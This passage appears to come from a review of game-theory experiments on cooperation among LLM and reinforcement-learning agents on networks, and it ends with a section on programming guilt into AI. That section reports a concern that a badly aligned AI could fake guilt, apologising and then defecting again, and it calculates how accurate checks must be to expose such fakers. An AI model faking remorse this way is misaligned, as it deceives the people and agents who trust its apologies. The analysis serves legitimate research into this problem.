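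The agents matched people's average cooperation rate but behaved differently. Their individual cooperation rates on the fixed grid had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. Their cooperation often changed more steeply with the number of cooperating neighbours than people's did, and after a defection on the fixed grid it changed in the opposite direction. Letting 20% of the agents choose at random reduced some of these differences but did not eliminate them. The match in average cooperation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked Llama 4 for that match. None of the nine models tested was a leading commercial model.

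Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave 50 agents running on a small Llama model different personalities and let them treat each neighbour separately. After 20 rounds, both agents cooperated on an average of 48% of links in a "regular" network with four neighbours each, and on 37% after many links had become random shortcuts. Qiu attributes the difference to tightly knit clusters, which shortcuts expose to exploitation. But the published properties of the regular network don't fit a lattice. Two random players are on average 3.0 links apart, compared with 3.8 on a 5 by 10 grid with joined edges, and 9% of the possible triangles exist, while such a grid has none. These figures look more like a network in which everyone has four randomly chosen neighbours. The network with few shortcuts had far more triangles but slightly less cooperation, so tight clusters can't be the explanation.

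Han, Battu and colleagues (2024, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*) repeated Rand's ring experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, and did not reproduce its result. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. GPT-4 cooperated more in a well-mixed population than on a ring, the opposite of what people did.

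Reinforcement-learning agents adjust their behaviour to the rewards they get, so they don't need to copy neighbours. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that plain reinforcement learning on a lattice typically ends with defectors dominating. Two 2026 models on four-neighbour lattices therefore add reputation. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents surrounded by neighbours with good reputations count the neighbours' average payoff as part of their own reward. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) also mixes reputation into the reward. Because these agents are not rewarded only for their own payoff, they face an easier dilemma than C and D players do.

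*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) placed 32 agents on randomly generated networks, none of them a square grid, with a benefit five times the cost. The agents saw what their partner did last but learned only from their own rewards. Sparse networks, where agents are many steps apart, had the most cooperation. On random networks with an average distance below 2.5 links, all runs but one ended with more than 80% mutual defection. On scale-free networks with an average distance above 3, mutual defection never exceeded 60%.

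Son's learners and Dercole's planners both ignore their neighbours' payoffs, yet the network matters for both. This contradicts the conjecture in the 2012 simulation paper that networks might be irrelevant under any rule that ignores those payoffs. Both kinds of agent respond to individual partners, which the people on the grids could not do.

### Guilt in artificial agents

In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, Theodor Cimpeanu suggests that designers may want to program guilt or other emotions into AI systems, partly because people may find it easier to trust an agent that thinks as they do. He says something that works like an emotion could also emerge on its own among AI agents that can change their own programs. Here, "guilt" has only the meaning defined in the model.

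Sarita Rosenstock, whose own model of guilt and apology requires that guilt be hard to fake, objects in the same article that a simulation contains many assumptions, so a single study supports only weak conclusions. She values this study for showing where guilt can and cannot last. The human experiments strengthen her point because they cast doubt on one of those assumptions, that players copy others based on payoff. The assumption may suit software better than people, because an operator can replace a badly performing agent with an exact copy of a better one.

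She also objects that it is unclear what would count as a verifiable cost for an AI. A chatbot can apologise without giving anything up, and a badly aligned system could pretend to be sorry and then offend again.

In the guilt model, a DGCS player gives up γs of its payoff to learn whether its partner feels guilt, and what it learns is always correct. Suppose instead that some defectors fake guilt without losing any payoff, and that each check exposes a fake with a certain probability. At b = 2, γ = 1.5 and γs = 0, two DGCS players earn 0.75 per round from each other, while a faker who is never exposed earns 1.8 per round from a DGCS player. If the result of one check holds for the whole match, the check has to expose more than 58% of fakes to keep a lone faker from earning more than the DGCS players around it. But a DGCS player checks again after every round in which it defects, and stops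 checking once it believes its partner. A faker who gets a new chance each round needs to succeed only once, so each check would have to expose about 89% of fakes.

Spending more on the check helps only if it makes the check more accurate, and it is hard to see what a partner could check in a chatbot's apology. Rosenstock mentions paying actual money as one cost that others could verify. An agent could leave a deposit and lose part of it after each defection. A third party would have to hold the deposit and decide what counts as a defection, and the guilt model has no third party.
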